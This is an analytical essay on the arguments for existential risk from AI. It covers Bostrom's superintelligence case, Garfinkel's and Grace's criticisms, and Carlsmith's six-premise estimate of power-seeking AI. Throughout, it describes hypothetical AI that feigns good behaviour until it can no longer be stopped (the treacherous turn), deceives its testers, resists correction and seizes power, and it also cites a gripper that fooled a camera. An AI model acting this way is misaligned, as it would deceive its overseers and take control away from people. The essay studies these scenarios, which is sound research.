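# Why researchers work on AI risk, and which arguments for it are strongest

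## What moves researchers and what holds up are two questions

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Safety researchers, including those who draft regulations as well as those who write code, work at AI companies, universities, nonprofits and government institutes. Many of them took up the work because they think AI could cause human extinction or permanently end human control over the future. Different arguments led them to that view, and the arguments that persuaded them are not necessarily the ones that hold up best to criticism.

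Mara, an invented example, was a physics student in 2015 when she read that a machine much cleverer than people, working towards a goal its makers had specified slightly wrong, would seize power to pursue that goal and would stop anyone from switching it off. She found the argument convincing and changed careers because of it. A decade later she doubts it, because the language models she uses every day pick up what people mean rather well, though nobody ever wrote a full specification of it. She no longer thinks the wrongly specified goal is the central problem. She still works on AI risk because she now thinks a few people in control of very capable AI could use it to take over a state and never have to give it back.

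Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, has held a position like hers. In a podcast interview, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he raised doubts about the field's classic arguments. Engineers can train a system to recognise faces or fly a helicopter without being able to specify either task precisely, and he questioned why they couldn't also train one to learn human preferences. He still rated work on AI safety and governance well above most alternatives, because there were plausible ways to help and few people were trying.

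Mara has changed her threat model, her causal account of how AI could lead to a catastrophe. Her old one involved misaligned AI, a system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Her new one is an AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or small group uses AI to seize lasting control of a state or the world. The AI in that scenario may follow its orders perfectly.

### Reasons that move, justify and persuade

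Philosophers distinguish two kinds of reason in cases like Mara's. A motivating reason is the consideration that led someone to act. A justifying reason, more often called a "normative" reason, supports the action whether or not it moves anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor who taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which counts in its favour and may also be why she introduces it. But a corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax would still be a good idea, even though she introduced it for a bad reason.

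Mara's motivating reason in 2015 was the argument about the badly specified goal. Whether that argument was good depends on its premises and logic, and her career change adds almost no support for it. Her friends might also explain a good deal of her decision. Perhaps two of them had already joined the field, and she would never have opened the book otherwise. She would never give her friends as her reason, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry allows for reasons that explain an action even though the person did not act in light of them.

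Mara may also have had a good reason in 2015 that her belief didn't depend on. Suppose she had already read about AI-assisted coups and agreed that they were a danger, but believed in AI risk only because of the runaway machine. *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. That link matters here because a list of all the arguments Mara accepted in 2015 would not show which one her belief depended on.

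Persuasion is also a separate question. An argument is persuasive if it changes minds, whether or not it is strong. This distinction is old. *Informal Logic*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes logic as treating an argument as an attempt to justify a conclusion, and rhetoric as treating it as an attempt to win over an audience. When Mara speaks to students, she opens with a story about an AI that resists being switched off. She uses it because it holds their attention, although it isn't why she joined or why she stays.

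Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, worried that the AI safety field's stated case had shifted over the years while its conclusions had not. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), he counted at least six distinct arguments, any one of which a person could accept while rejecting the others. He wrote that when a field's reasons change but its conclusions don't, that is a warning sign of motivated thinking. But he also compared the field to people who worried about nuclear weapons before anyone had built one. They might have feared deliberate use, an accident, an unexpectedly large chain reaction or political upheaval, and they could have been right to worry even if they disagreed about why.

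Mara should check whether the danger of a takeover would bring her into the field today if she had never held the old view. She thinks it would, but her salary and ten years of friendships now depend on the answer, so she would be wise to have someone else look at the argument.

Sceptics can make the opposite mistake, treating the failure of one argument for a conclusion as proof that the conclusion is false. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argued that many people dismiss existential risk altogether because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible. In his view, the deeper danger is the power that such a technology would confer, which remains even if no machine ever goes rogue.

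### What makes an argument strong

A strong argument is one whose conclusion follows, whose premises are plausible and few, and which survives the best known objections. Five questions test for this:

1. Does the conclusion follow from the premises?
2. How plausible is each premise?
3. How many contested assumptions does the argument need?
4. What evidence bears on those assumptions?
5. Do the best objections have replies?

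Counting an argument's assumptions matters more than usual here because arguments about future technology tend to rely on many premises, and each uncertain premise adds doubt. If an argument needs four premises, each 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all four are true is about 41%. With eight such premises, it is 17%. This calculation is easy to misuse, though. Premises about AI are rarely independent, and a critic can make the result too low by splitting one claim into several and ignoring that each part, if true, makes the next more likely. The result is also only the chance that this argument's premises are all true, and other arguments may support the same conclusion.

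*List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, sets out ten arguments as premises with counterarguments. One of the shortest is that AI will have very large impacts, and large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks. Neither premise is outlandish, but the conclusion is weak because the increase in risk could be tiny. One objection is that electricity also has enormous effects on the world, yet people don't generally regard power companies as a threat to human survival.

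The argument that convinced Mara belongs to a family with more steps and a much stronger conclusion. Its premises are that people will build AI systems that pursue goals, that they will fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and that the systems will be competent enough to gain power. The conclusion is that AI will control the future in ways that are bad for people. AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments* calls this the most suggestive argument for its scenario, "though not watertight", because destroying everything is a very improbable sort of event and the burden of proof is therefore high. An argument with few premises often concludes less, so a fair comparison has to consider the conclusions as well as the number of steps.

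AI Impacts warns that the ten arguments on its list often concern the same causal path to the same catastrophe and differ only in the concepts they use. Someone who found all ten mildly convincing and added up the risks would count some catastrophes several times.

The tests apply to sceptics as much as to believers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI does now. The conclusion would follow well enough from the premises, but one of them, that such talk feeds hype and investment, is doubtful. Funding for generative AI did rise almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the growth. They thought it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT set off both the investment and the alarm. Even if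 the talk did bring in money, some of that money could go towards fixing present harms.

### Four quantities that people confuse

Swoboda and colleagues found that writers on both sides used "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" interchangeably, and proposed keeping "existential" mainly for extinction. A wider definition suits this subject better, in which an existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential or control over its future. The narrow definition would exclude a dictatorship that AI made permanent, so Mara's work would not count as work on existential risk.

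Lesser catastrophes need to be considered separately. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to 2030. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from AI systems with dangerous capabilities if governments and companies carried on as they were. Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Harm on that scale would be terrible, but humanity would recover from it.

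P(doom) is a nickname for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Surveys differ on the exact event and the deadline. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it was that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without setting a deadline. Kauk (2026) summarised the 1,321 answers in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0 to 70%.

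A scenario's conditional share is the probability that it was the cause if an AI catastrophe has happened. Multiplying that share by p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, gives the scenario's own probability. Someone with a p(doom) of 20% who gives human takeover a conditional share of 30% thinks there is a 6% chance of catastrophe by that route. The share alone reveals very little about how worried to be. With the researchers' median p(doom) of 5%, the same 30% share yields 1.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median answer in the 40–60% band to a slightly different question. At the middle of that band, the same share yields 15%.

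Asking people to name the most likely cause of a catastrophe does not quite measure the conditional share, which is the probability of each cause if the catastrophe occurs. Kauk put Grace's question to 241 language models and then asked what the main cause would most likely be if the catastrophe occurred. At the models' default settings, 88% of the answers named loss of control over AI. But if every model gave loss of control a 40% share and three other causes 20% each, all of the answers would name loss of control, even though its share was only 40%.

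Where another researcher would help most depends on how far one more person's work would lower the probability of each risk, which the 6% figure doesn't measure. Suppose a thousand people already work on the 6% scenario and a dozen on another with a probability of 2%. The next recruit might well do more good on the smaller risk, unless work on it makes no difference. Skills matter too. One contributor to the forum thread *Best arguments against worrying about AI risk* pointed out that someone with a strong interest in biology could accept that AI is the biggest problem in the world and still do better to work on biological risks.

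How much people worry about a risk may not match how probable they think it is. In *Worry and Risk Perception*, Sjöberg (1998) found only a weak correlation between how large people judged a risk to be and how much they worried about it, even when both questions concerned the same hazard. That study was not about AI, but Saeri and colleagues found something similar when they surveyed experts. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked 8th of 24 when experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, but 20th by rated severity. Part of the gap may come from the survey's design, since experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise but chose their top concerns from the whole list. The severity scale may also have missed something they cared about.

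### Which evidence answers which question

A survey can't establish that an argument is strong. That requires checking the premises against evidence, such as how AI systems behave in tests or how past technologies spread, and seeing whether the objections have answers. Expert opinion can give some indirect support, and it is the tenth argument on the AI Impacts list. The list also gives the objection that most of the expert groups have no demonstrated skill at forecasting, and that none is known to have shown skill at predicting speculative events more than five years ahead.

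Expert opinion is weaker still when people defer, adopting a belief because others hold it without assessing the reasons themselves. A thousand answers may then reflect only a few dozen independent judgments. The language models are an extreme case. Their estimates clustered tightly around 10%, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, so Kauk thought they were unlikely to have reached the figure independently.

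Surveys of likelihood show what respondents believe, or at least what they are willing to write down, but not what motivates their work. Someone who puts p(doom) at 5% may work on AI risk full time because 5% of everybody is a great many people. Another person may put it at 50% and work in an unrelated field because they see nothing useful to do about it. Estimates of how likely each cause would be, given a catastrophe, don't reveal motives either. A researcher might think misaligned AI is the most likely cause and still work on human takeover because hardly anyone else does.

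Researchers can test which arguments change minds by showing people different ones at random and comparing their answers before and after. This measures persuasion among the participants, who may be quite unlike the people who joined the field.

To learn researchers' motives, we have to ask them directly or find a record from the time. Asking is less reliable when the question is about the past. If asked today why she works on AI risk, Mara will talk about concentrated power, which is her current reason. If asked why she joined, she may give the same answer, because it is the argument she now finds respectable and she has been making it for years. The essay she sent with her first job application would be better evidence of why she joined.

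## The original argument for AI risk and how the stated case changed

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave the fullest version of the argument that moved Mara in 2015. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field, had made much of the same case in earlier essays. Ben Garfinkel said in 2020 that a lot of people he knew in the field had become interested in AI risk through the book or those essays. The book drew him in too.

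### Bostrom's argument, step by step

A superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Soon after machines reach human level, one of them becomes superintelligent.
2. That machine might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination.
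3. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis), so nobody can assume that a very clever machine will care about people.
4. Most final goals give a machine reason to pursue the same subgoals, such as protecting itself and acquiring resources (the instrumental convergence thesis).
5. People depend on resources that the machine could use, and human bodies are themselves usable matter. A machine with enough power and no concern for people could therefore wipe them out in the course of pursuing something else.

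Bostrom worded his conclusion carefully. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructed it as the claim that existential catastrophe is a "plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion, and that the explosion itself is only a serious possibility.

For the jump in capability, Bostrom used a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

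Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. After a point Bostrom called the crossover, most of the effort comes from the system itself. If that effort grows in proportion to the system's intelligence while recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

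Katja Grace, who later ran the survey of AI researchers, summarised this chapter for a reading group in *Superintelligence 6*. Bostrom distinguished a fast takeoff (minutes to days) from a moderate one (months or years) and a slow one (decades or centuries). He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but didn't rule out a slow one. Grace didn't think the argument held, and her main doubt was how a project would get anywhere near the crossover. She imagined Google making its search engine 10% faster to use. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so the company's next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast, and feedback that weak takes a very long time to build into an explosion.

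An obvious objection is that engineers would test such a machine before releasing it. Bostrom answered that a weak machine with bad goals has reason to behave well, because good behaviour gets it released, and it can drop the pretence once nobody can stop it. He called this the treacherous turn. In a passage republished as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagined years in which driverless trucks crash and military drones fire on civilians. The accidents become rarer as the systems improve, and everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then test a far more general machine in a closed environment, get excellent results and release it.

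If, as this answer implies, safe and dangerous machines would pass the tests equally often, engineers learn nothing from a pass, and the same reasoning would let them suspect any well-behaved system. The worry only makes sense for machines clever enough to fool their testers. Bostrom's argument needs the sudden jump in capability to explain why people would meet such a machine without first meeting many that were worse at deception.

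### Which steps need the jump

Orthogonality and instrumental convergence are claims about what goals a capable agent would have. Whether they are true does not depend on whether the agent took a century to develop or appeared overnight.

A decisive advantage does seem to require very fast change. In *Superintelligence 7*, the reading group's discussion of that chapter led by Grace (2014), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. If the team became 10,000 times more productive, its output would match that of a $10 trillion economy, still a modest fraction of the world's. With a 1,000-fold increase, it would be smaller than the world's militaries. Christiano agreed that a very fast change could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone else. Without a fast change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

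Others in that discussion cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each brought down an empire with a few hundred men. The comparison is shaky because the Spanish also carried diseases and found many local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a human war. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* defends a related claim, that one faction could gain a decisive advantage even if AI developed like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, though it concedes that a key argument in the original version was flawed. A takeover is still possible in a gradual transition, but people who make this argument have to explain how one system would get so far ahead of rivals that are also improving.

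The jump also affects how much good early safety work can do. A speaker in *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles* noted that if one system quickly takes control of everything, changing its goals beforehand has an enormous effect. If many generations of AI slowly take over the economy, the effect of changing the earliest ones is much harder to predict. So anyone who no longer expects the jump should probably lower their estimate of the danger, and perhaps also of what today's researchers can do about it.

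### The case in 2019

Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, compared Bostrom's argument with what people in the field were writing five years later. He identified three features of the original argument: misalignment as the source of the danger, a sharp jump in capability, and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe is likely. He thought much of the rest of the argument depended on the jump, because without it engineers could learn from trial and error and would probably catch weaker systems trying and failing to deceive them.

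Christiano and Grace no longer assumed a sudden jump in AI capabilities, but they still argued that misalignment was a risk. They argued that companies might deploy misaligned AIs throughout the economy, and that human values would then gradually lose influence over the future. Adamczewski thought they left open whether this would count as an existential risk.

Other writers had dropped misalignment as well. They worried that people would misuse AI, that it would make war between great powers more likely, or that competition would wear away much of what people value. These arguments don't require a jump, but Adamczewski thought the harms would rarely be existential in scale. It also wasn't clear to him why these writers singled out AI from other important technologies. Nobody had yet worked out the newer arguments in nearly as much detail as Bostrom had worked out his. Yet AI remained the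 priority as the arguments changed, and Adamczewski could not always tell which argument was motivating people.

Richard Ngo listed six similarly varied arguments that January in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*. One was Bostrom and Yudkowsky's. Another was that engineers don't know how to give a machine the goal they have in mind, even when they know exactly what they want. A third was that fairly ordinary AIs could come to run the economy while any company that slows down loses out to its competitors. A fourth was that no human could safely hold absolute power. The other two were misuse and the size of AI's impact.

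In a note he later added to *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Ngo took some of this back. He now saw the three arguments about misaligned goals, along with the strong version of the argument from large impacts, as aspects of a single "second species" argument. According to that argument, humans control the world largely because of their intelligence, so machines much more intelligent than humans will probably end up in control unless someone finds a reliable way to prevent it. Some of the variety that had worried him came from how he had divided up the arguments.

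Some versions of the argument still include a jump to superhuman AI. *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* bases it on AI systems that automate AI research, and predicts that the result will bring a decisive military advantage. *The Problem*, a recent restatement of the classic case, predicts that AI will drastically outperform people once it can do the full range of human cognitive work. One reader objected to its line about how soon machines become superhuman after reaching human level, arguing that in chess, Go, mathematics and image recognition, "very soon" had meant anything up to about ten years. Someone who defended the basic point agreed that the line was "decidedly hyperbolic".

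### Garfinkel's criticisms

In his 2020 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Garfinkel went through the premises of the classic argument. He began with the jump, which he called the "brain in a box" scenario, in which AI changes the world fairly little until, within a day or perhaps a month, somebody has a system with roughly human abilities on a hard drive. He put the chance of anything like this below 10%, though he called the number somewhat made up. He expected AI instead to take on more tasks each year as computing power grew and small improvements accumulated.

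The best counterargument Garfinkel knew came from evolution. Humans went from making only crude tools to reaching the moon in a small number of generations, so AI might improve just as abruptly. He had not seen anyone develop that argument for more than a page, so he gave it little weight. Some people told him this was unfair, and they had a point, since a short argument can be right. He also accepted that if AI made human labour irrelevant within ten years, something "pretty jumpy" would have happened.

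Gradual progress mattered to him because it would bring warnings. He recalled a robotic gripper that had learned, in simulation, to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be handling the object. Children lie for years before they do it well, and he expected that AI systems would likewise be caught deceiving people while they were still bad at it. This is a persuasive reason to think people would notice the problem, but a weaker reason to think they would fix it. A company may notice that its system occasionally deceives people, not know how to stop it, and keep selling the system because it is useful.

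Garfinkel next disputed the idea that machines keep getting smarter and researchers must work out how to give them good goals before time runs out. He thought the two kinds of progress were linked. Suppose engineers train a cleaning robot by rewarding it for removing dust, and it throws out dusty valuables and tears open the sofa cushions to get at the dust inside. That robot wouldn't be a useful product, so the engineers have to get better at conveying what people want before they can sell one. He conceded that this protection is weaker where mistakes are hard to see. An AI that plans cities might be aligned well enough for its plans to look sensible, and its designers might not notice the flaws until people had lived with them for years.

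He also objected to reasoning from the range of possible designs. Proponents often argued that because most goals would lead a sufficiently capable machine to do terrible things, a machine that did terrible things was likely. But most ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open. With 100 windows, each open or shut, there are 2^100 arrangements, and only one has every window shut, yet engineers choose that one. To predict what they will build, we need to know how the design process selects among the possibilities, which we can't learn by counting them.

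A newer argument, about mesa-optimisation, did address the process. In mesa-optimisation, training produces a system with goals of its own that differ from the ones its trainers rewarded. For example, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans invented contraception. Garfinkel found the idea hard to assess because its proponents had only recently begun to set it out. He thought that here, too, gradual progress would reveal the problem early. Later versions of the takeover argument rely heavily on mesa-optimisation.

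All this lowered his estimate of the chance of an existential accident by roughly a factor of ten. He became more concerned about other ways AI could affect the long-term future, but not enough to offset the drop. He compared his position to finding a doubtful assumption and some missing steps in a published proof. The theorem might be true, and somebody might repair the proof, but nobody has proved it yet.

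His continued support for the field was consistent with this. If someone starts at 10%, a tenfold drop still leaves a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe, which is worth a great deal of effort to prevent. He noted that Hollywood had spent more on the 2017 film *The Boss Baby* than anyone had ever spent on AI safety and governance research with the long term in mind, and said the field deserved at least five times what the film cost. But he would not have urged a biologist happily working on pandemics to switch to AI.

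### Replies to the criticisms

Some defenders of the classic case replied that Garfinkel had attacked claims Bostrom never made. The texts partly support them. Bostrom allowed for a takeoff lasting years, and his story of the treacherous turn begins with a long period in which AI spreads through the economy and causes accidents. But those accidents are errors of judgment, whereas Garfinkel expected people to see failed attempts at deception, and the passage does not explain why there would be none. Garfinkel also complained that, as far as he could remember, the book never directly compared a sudden arrival of human-level AI with a gradual one. If so, the defenders' reply supports part of his criticism, because Bostrom did not defend the assumption Garfinkel was attacking.

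Others said that the abstract arguments were correct but that people had applied them too literally. According to the orthogonality thesis, a highly intelligent machine could have a terrible goal. Concluding that the machines people actually build will have one requires further premises about training. There is little disagreement about this. Garfinkel himself defended the thesis against critics who thought a superintelligence would be too clever to do anything as stupid as turning the world into paperclips, but he denied that such theses come close to establishing a high risk. His criticisms leave intact the intuitive argument that if AI systems become more powerful than people and have different goals, people may be unable to stop them. The argument most needs evidence for why engineers would fail to notice or correct the difference in time, which is difficult to show.

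The third reply was that only the emphasis had changed. In the comments on *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, an early advocate told Ngo that many of the arguments that seemed new were old. The advocate said people had worried from the start about human failings and about competition between many AIs, and had favoured a single dominant AI partly for that reason. Ngo accepted that this might explain some of the change, but he still thought people in the field had come to worry less about machines that rewrite themselves and more about what happens as hardware scales up, and that more of them now expected a slow takeoff.

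Another commenter argued that the successes of narrow AI systems had removed the need for the jump, one of the argument's more doubtful premises. If taking over the world requires 500 separate abilities, it is hard to see how anyone could build them all, so an AI would have to develop most of them by improving itself, but if it requires only five, engineers might build them directly.

### What a change of argument shows

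Ngo and the early advocate disagreed about whether the shift counted against the field. The advocate said any important field would revise its arguments somewhat, and this one had not done so more than he would have expected. Ngo said he had found more revision than he had thought there was, so he should become slightly less confident.

The disagreement depends on how often young fields change their arguments even when they are right. Suppose someone thinks it is 50% likely that AI poses a serious existential risk. If a young field would change its arguments 80% of the time when the danger is real and 90% of the time when it isn't, learning of a change should lower that estimate only to 47%. If the 80% figure were 30% instead, the estimate should fall to 25%. Nobody has counted how often fields that turned out to be right changed their arguments, but the early history of most sciences suggests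 that it is common, so the smaller adjustment seems more reasonable.

The conclusion was also less constant than it looked, because someone can come to think catastrophe is much less likely and still believe that AI should be a priority. If a 1% chance of catastrophe is enough to make AI a priority, a person whose estimate falls from 20% to 2% will still say it is one.

There is also a selection effect, because the people still in the field are not a fair sample of those who joined it. Suppose 100 people join because of Bostrom's argument and 60 later reject it. Of those 60, 40 stop believing that AI is a priority and leave, while 20 find another reason to stay. The 60 people now in the field all agree that AI is a priority, and a third of them give a new argument for it. An outsider would see the same conclusion supported by different reasons, even though 40% of the original members had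 abandoned that conclusion.

The shift makes the case for AI risk harder to criticize, because a critic can refute an argument and then learn that hardly anyone was relying on it. In *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, Barnett (2023) asked which article he should rebut ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement whose members fund and staff much of the field). He disagreed with the standard case on about a dozen points and could not tell which of them its supporters thought essential. Several of these points came from the 2014 argument, including the treacherous turn and the idea of a distinct moment at which human-level AI arrives. He eventually settled on two articles that another researcher had suggested.

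There are three main explanations for the shift: people found better reasons, they changed their minds, or they kept the conclusion after losing the support for it. If people found better reasons, the new arguments should be based on new evidence, as the point about the 500 abilities is, and they should convince people with no career or friendships at stake. If people changed their minds, their probabilities and plans should have changed too, as Garfinkel's did, and surveys can be used to measure how many other researchers lowered their estimate of the classic scenario. If people kept the conclusion without support, we should find some who gave up a premise they had once called essential, kept the same probability, and only later found a new argument to support it.

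Ngo doubted that any single explanation accounted for most of the shift. He also suggested that the new arguments often came from newcomers who had joined because of the original case, found fault with it and written their own. The arguments could change in this way without anyone rationalising, although newcomers who have already changed careers have an obvious incentive to find a replacement for the original case.

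The literature around 2020 is the best evidence that people sometimes kept the conclusion after their reasons for it had weakened. The field was still gaining money and people, but the most detailed argument for it had serious gaps, and many of the proposed replacements existed only as blog posts. Garfinkel said he would not have felt comfortable advocating spending on that scale if the whole case had rested on those posts. The spending may still have been justified, because a small chance of catastrophe in a neglected area can be enough. To find out whether people reasoned this way at the time, we would need probabilities they wrote down before the criticisms appeared, and some record of which premises they would have had to give up before they stopped supporting the work.

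## The argument that misaligned AI will take power

A year after Garfinkel's interview, the misalignment argument was stated much more carefully by Joe Carlsmith, who worked for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on existential risk. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) splits the argument into six premises and gives a probability for each. Carlsmith had read Garfinkel and other critics, and his version doesn't require a sudden jump in capability or a single AI that dominates the world.

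### Six premises and a product

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand fairly accurately what power over people would let them do. He calls them APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. If such a system had bad objectives, it would have reason to work against anyone trying to correct it, unlike radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to avoid being cleaned up.

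| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, doing more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
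| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The full product is 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%.

Carlsmith based the 65% for feasibility on his own forecast of AI progress. He was fairly confident about the incentives because planning seemed useful for so many jobs, though he allowed that collections of specialised tools might do those jobs instead. He was torn about alignment. He expected it to be very difficult to build a system that wouldn't seek power in any circumstances, but engineers only need one that doesn't seek power in the circumstances it will meet. He thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot.

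If flawed systems are tempting to use, Carlsmith expected the less responsible companies to use them and others to follow for fear of being left behind. This is the main reason for his 65% estimate of the chance of serious damage. He thought total disempowerment was less likely because a trillion dollars of damage is only about six Hurricane Katrinas, and people might well respond in time. After nuclear accidents, countries such as the United States built fewer reactors, and nearly everyone has avoided human cloning.

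Carlsmith had limited confidence in the total. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and his lowest and highest figures for the premises gave totals of about 1% and about 40%. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10%. His note on the change gives no new figures for the premises. If the other premises kept their old figures, even certainty that APS systems will be built would raise the total only to 7.9%, so he had probably become more pessimistic about something else as well.

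### How the form of the argument changes the answer

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, started from the other end and asked how humanity might survive. They found four main ways:

- The science proves too hard, and nobody can build extremely powerful AI.
- Humanity bans the research.
- Powerful AI arrives, but its goals don't lead it to destroy people.
- Powerful AI with dangerous goals arrives, but people can reliably detect it and disable it.

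Humanity is destroyed only if all four routes to survival fail, so the probability of doom is the product of the four probabilities of failure, each estimated assuming the earlier routes have failed. Someone who gives each route a 10% chance of working gets 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. At 50% each, the probability of doom is about 6%, and at 90% each it is 0.01%. Cappelen and his co-authors thought 90% for each was unreasonably optimistic, because every route faces serious obstacles. For example, a ban has to hold among rivals who each gain by breaking it, and oversight has to keep working as the systems become more capable.

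These figures aren't directly comparable to Carlsmith's 5%. Cappelen and his co-authors included scenarios in which terrorists misuse AI, and they considered a period of a few thousand years. An annual risk of only 0.1% adds up to about 86% over 2,000 years. On the other hand, they didn't count AI taking political control as doom if it left people free to run their own lives, while Carlsmith might well count that as disempowerment.

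The form of the argument would affect the estimate even if the events were identical. Imagine a cautious reader who assigns 10% to any specific, speculative claim about the future. Faced with Carlsmith's six premises, this reader multiplies six 10% probabilities together and gets a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. Faced with four survival stories, the same reader assigns 10% to each and gets a 66% chance of disaster, because that is how likely all four are to fail. The estimates differ because the reader doubts the steps towards disaster in the first case and the ways of avoiding it in the second.

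A perfectly consistent person would get the same answer from both forms. Carlsmith rewrote his premises as chances of escape at each step (35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%), and they still imply a 95% chance of avoiding this catastrophe. Few people are that consistent, so it matters whether optimists or pessimists have to produce the story. Cappelen and his co-authors see it as an advantage that their method makes optimists say how humanity will survive. That seems fair up to a point, but disasters often fail to happen for reasons nobody listed beforehand. Their method lets readers add a category for other survival stories, and giving it a 50% chance would cut the pessimist's estimate from 66% to 33%.

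People have also long disputed whether to multiply this many probabilities at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls doing so the "multiple stage fallacy". People don't fully imagine the earlier premises coming true. Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment applies to a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. A reader who answers for today's world instead might say 10%, which cuts the total from 5% to 1.3%. People also hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so each extra premise lowers the total. And the catastrophe could happen even if a premise were false, for example if someone built a dangerous system out of curiosity.

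Carlsmith accepted the last point and treated the product of his probabilities as a lower bound. He defended the method by observing that some outcomes require many things to happen, and that an argument with fewer premises may just leave some of its steps unstated. As a check, he wrote a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. The check is weak because he chose the new numbers to agree with the old ones. Giving the long version to one group of people and the short version to another would be more informative.

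Survival stories have the same weakness. Someone who thinks oversight has a 50% chance of working in general should lower that figure for cases where alignment has failed, because a system working against its overseers is harder to oversee. In both forms of the argument, people who treat the steps as independent will usually underestimate the probability of doom that their own beliefs imply.

### Would the systems want power badly enough?

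Mara came to doubt the classic argument because language models seemed to pick up what people mean. Katja Grace raised a similar doubt in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She challenged the claim that human values are fragile, so that leaving out a single one, such as our dislike of boredom, could produce a future that repeats one pleasant moment forever. She pointed out that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet image generators almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might leave it out, and a person writing down human values from memory might miss one, but a system that learns from a great many examples makes smaller mistakes. People's values also differ from one another, so an AI whose values were slightly off might be no worse than a stranger.

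The best reply is that an AI could learn what people value without caring about it. Grace acknowledged that training might produce a system like the one in Bostrom's treacherous turn, which only imitates the intended values. Its real goals could be almost anything. The comparison with faces doesn't address this possibility, because an image generator doesn't draw realistic faces to hide some other goal.

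Grace also doubted that useful AI systems would pursue their goals relentlessly. A household robot built from a huge number of reflexes, each for one situation, could keep a house tidy without ever looking for new ways to do so. Businesses might prefer such machines, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in ways nobody foresaw. Carlsmith has a good reply, because he deliberately avoided assuming that AI systems would be perfect maximisers. His argument requires only that they make plans in which power is sometimes useful. Companies have since worked hard to build agents that plan.

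Her point about time is harder to answer. Someone who mainly wants to win the timed chess game they are playing doesn't start saving for a better coach, because the coaching would come too late to help. Similarly, taking over the world is worthwhile only for a system that cares about fairly distant results, and hardly any customers want an agent that plans for the next century. Training on short tasks might still produce long-term goals by accident, but nobody has shown that it usually would.

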